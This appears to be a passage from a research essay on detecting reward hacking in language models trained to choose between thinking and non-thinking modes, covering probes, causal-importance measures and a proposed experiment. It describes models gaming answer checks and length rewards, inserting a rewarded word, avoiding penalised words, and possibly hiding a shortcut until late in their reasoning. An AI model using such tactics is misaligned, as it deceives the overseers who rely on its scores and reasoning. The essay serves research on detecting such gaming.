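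Models can commit to an answer early on hard questions as well as easy ones. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens on harder benchmarks came after the model's predicted answer last changed. The point of commitment also varies between questions. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that stopping every response at the same fraction of its length reduced accuracy more than stopping where a probe detected commitment, especially on AIME 2025.

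Forced answers can also make a model look committed when it isn't. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), answers that early samples agreed on were right only 27.5% of the time, while letting the same reasoning finish gave 85.2%. Two ways of asking for the answer at the same point were about equally accurate but could produce different wrong answers. A model that had settled on a wrong answer should have given it both times, so the prompt was probably forcing a guess. This is a bigger problem for ConfLens than for TRACE, because a confident wrong guess raises the ConfLens score but fails a sound answer check.

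Wang, Joshi and colleagues recognise that overthinking can raise TRACE scores, and suggest adjusting the threshold using questions known to contain no loopholes. This adjustment may not be enough for a model trained to be brief. Training with AdaptThink made the larger model's direct answers on GSM8K more accurate, which should raise its TRACE scores without any cheating. It would be fairer to compare a suspected model's direct accuracy with an honest model's on the same question. If the honest model passes 20% of the time without reasoning and the suspected model passes every time, the difference is worth investigating.

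TRACE has no reasoning to cut in no-thinking mode, so the researchers' evaluation excluded the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped reasoning. Changing the hint or renaming the trains would still work as tests, but someone has to suspect the particular shortcut first.

### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

An outcome reward doesn't require the model to use the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether training makes the reasoning matter more. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model assigns to its final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

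$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution covers two outcomes, giving that answer or not. If the probability of giving it is 0.9 throughout, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last moment, then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

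They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also measured how well another model could work out the answer from the written reasoning without seeing the question, and this fell on 17 tasks.

They then trained the model to answer the same tasks directly. Direct answering was about 5 points more accurate on average than reasoning on tasks where both measures had ended up low, while reasoning was 18 points more accurate on the others. Low causal importance can therefore indicate that a task suits no-thinking mode, and it doesn't by itself indicate cheating.

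The same ambiguity affects *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025). When only the final label was rewarded, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The paper calls this reward hacking, but the model may not have needed the explanations to choose a label. A collapse in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is harder to explain as efficiency, because one small model's answers to health questions shrank from 808 tokens to about one and its scores from more reliable checkers fell below their starting level.

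Yu and colleagues found two ways to make a model's answers depend more on its reasoning. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, they fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. Causal importance then reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy was also higher. Their second method, adding causal importance to the reward, increased causal importance without lowering accuracy.

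Rewarding causal importance gives no credit to a correct answer that needed no reasoning, so in an adaptive model it would work against a mode bonus. It is also close to penalising high TRACE scores, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect would teach a model to hide its shortcut until the end of the reasoning. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning also became easier for another model to follow, which is encouraging, but they had planted no loopholes, so they did not test whether the model would hide its use of one.

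### What AdapThink means by reward hacking

Xu, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *AdapThink* that their method, which adjusts how much a model reflects, is robust against reward hacking. It shortened responses by 17% to 21% and raised performance by more than 6 points on mathematics and programming. The abstract doesn't define reward hacking, but an earlier version, also called *AdapThink* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), measures it by how often strings of 40 words or tokens repeat in a response.

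On MATH500, the repetition rate was 0.7% for AdapThink, 0.3% for ordinary GRPO and 10.8% for LCPO, a method that penalises any departure from a target length. LCPO's target was 2,048 tokens, so a model that finished early could get a higher reward by repeating itself. This would game the length term, but it doesn't show whether the model also games the answer check.

A model could game AdapThink's own reward in a different way. In the 2025 version, when at least half of the sampled answers are right, the reward falls as words such as "alternatively" and "however" become more frequent. A model could avoid these words while still exploring alternatives. The repetition test wouldn't detect this either.

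### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have used an answer check with a known flaw to train a model to choose between thinking and non-thinking modes. The closest is in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), which trained separate thinking and non-thinking versions of Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that included a large bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely".

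| Training step | Non-thinking model uses the word | Thinking model uses the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model learned the trick sooner, but by the end both models almost always used it. Neither model could choose its mode, and the trick saved no tokens, so the result doesn't show what a brevity reward would do.

The train puzzles would suit a direct test because the renamed check can reliably identify shortcuts. Researchers could take a model that already uses both modes and train copies of it under four conditions, combining the weak or the renamed check with a reward that does or doesn't favour brevity. Forcing half of the samples into each mode would keep mode collapse from confounding the comparison. Each condition would need several runs, each at least 500 steps long because gaming started late in Helff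 and colleagues' experiment.

The main measure would be the share of answers that pass the weak check but fail the renamed one. If the argument is right, adding the brevity reward should raise this share among models trained with the weak check. If it does, forcing the trained models into each mode would show whether they had learned to use the shortcut without reasoning.

The experiment should also vary how hard the shortcut is to find. A brevity reward should make the model use an obvious shortcut sooner, but it might delay or prevent the use of one that takes thousands of tokens to discover. The reward should increase cheating most on puzzles that the starting model solves reliably but only at length, because on harder puzzles the weak check alone already strongly rewards cheating.
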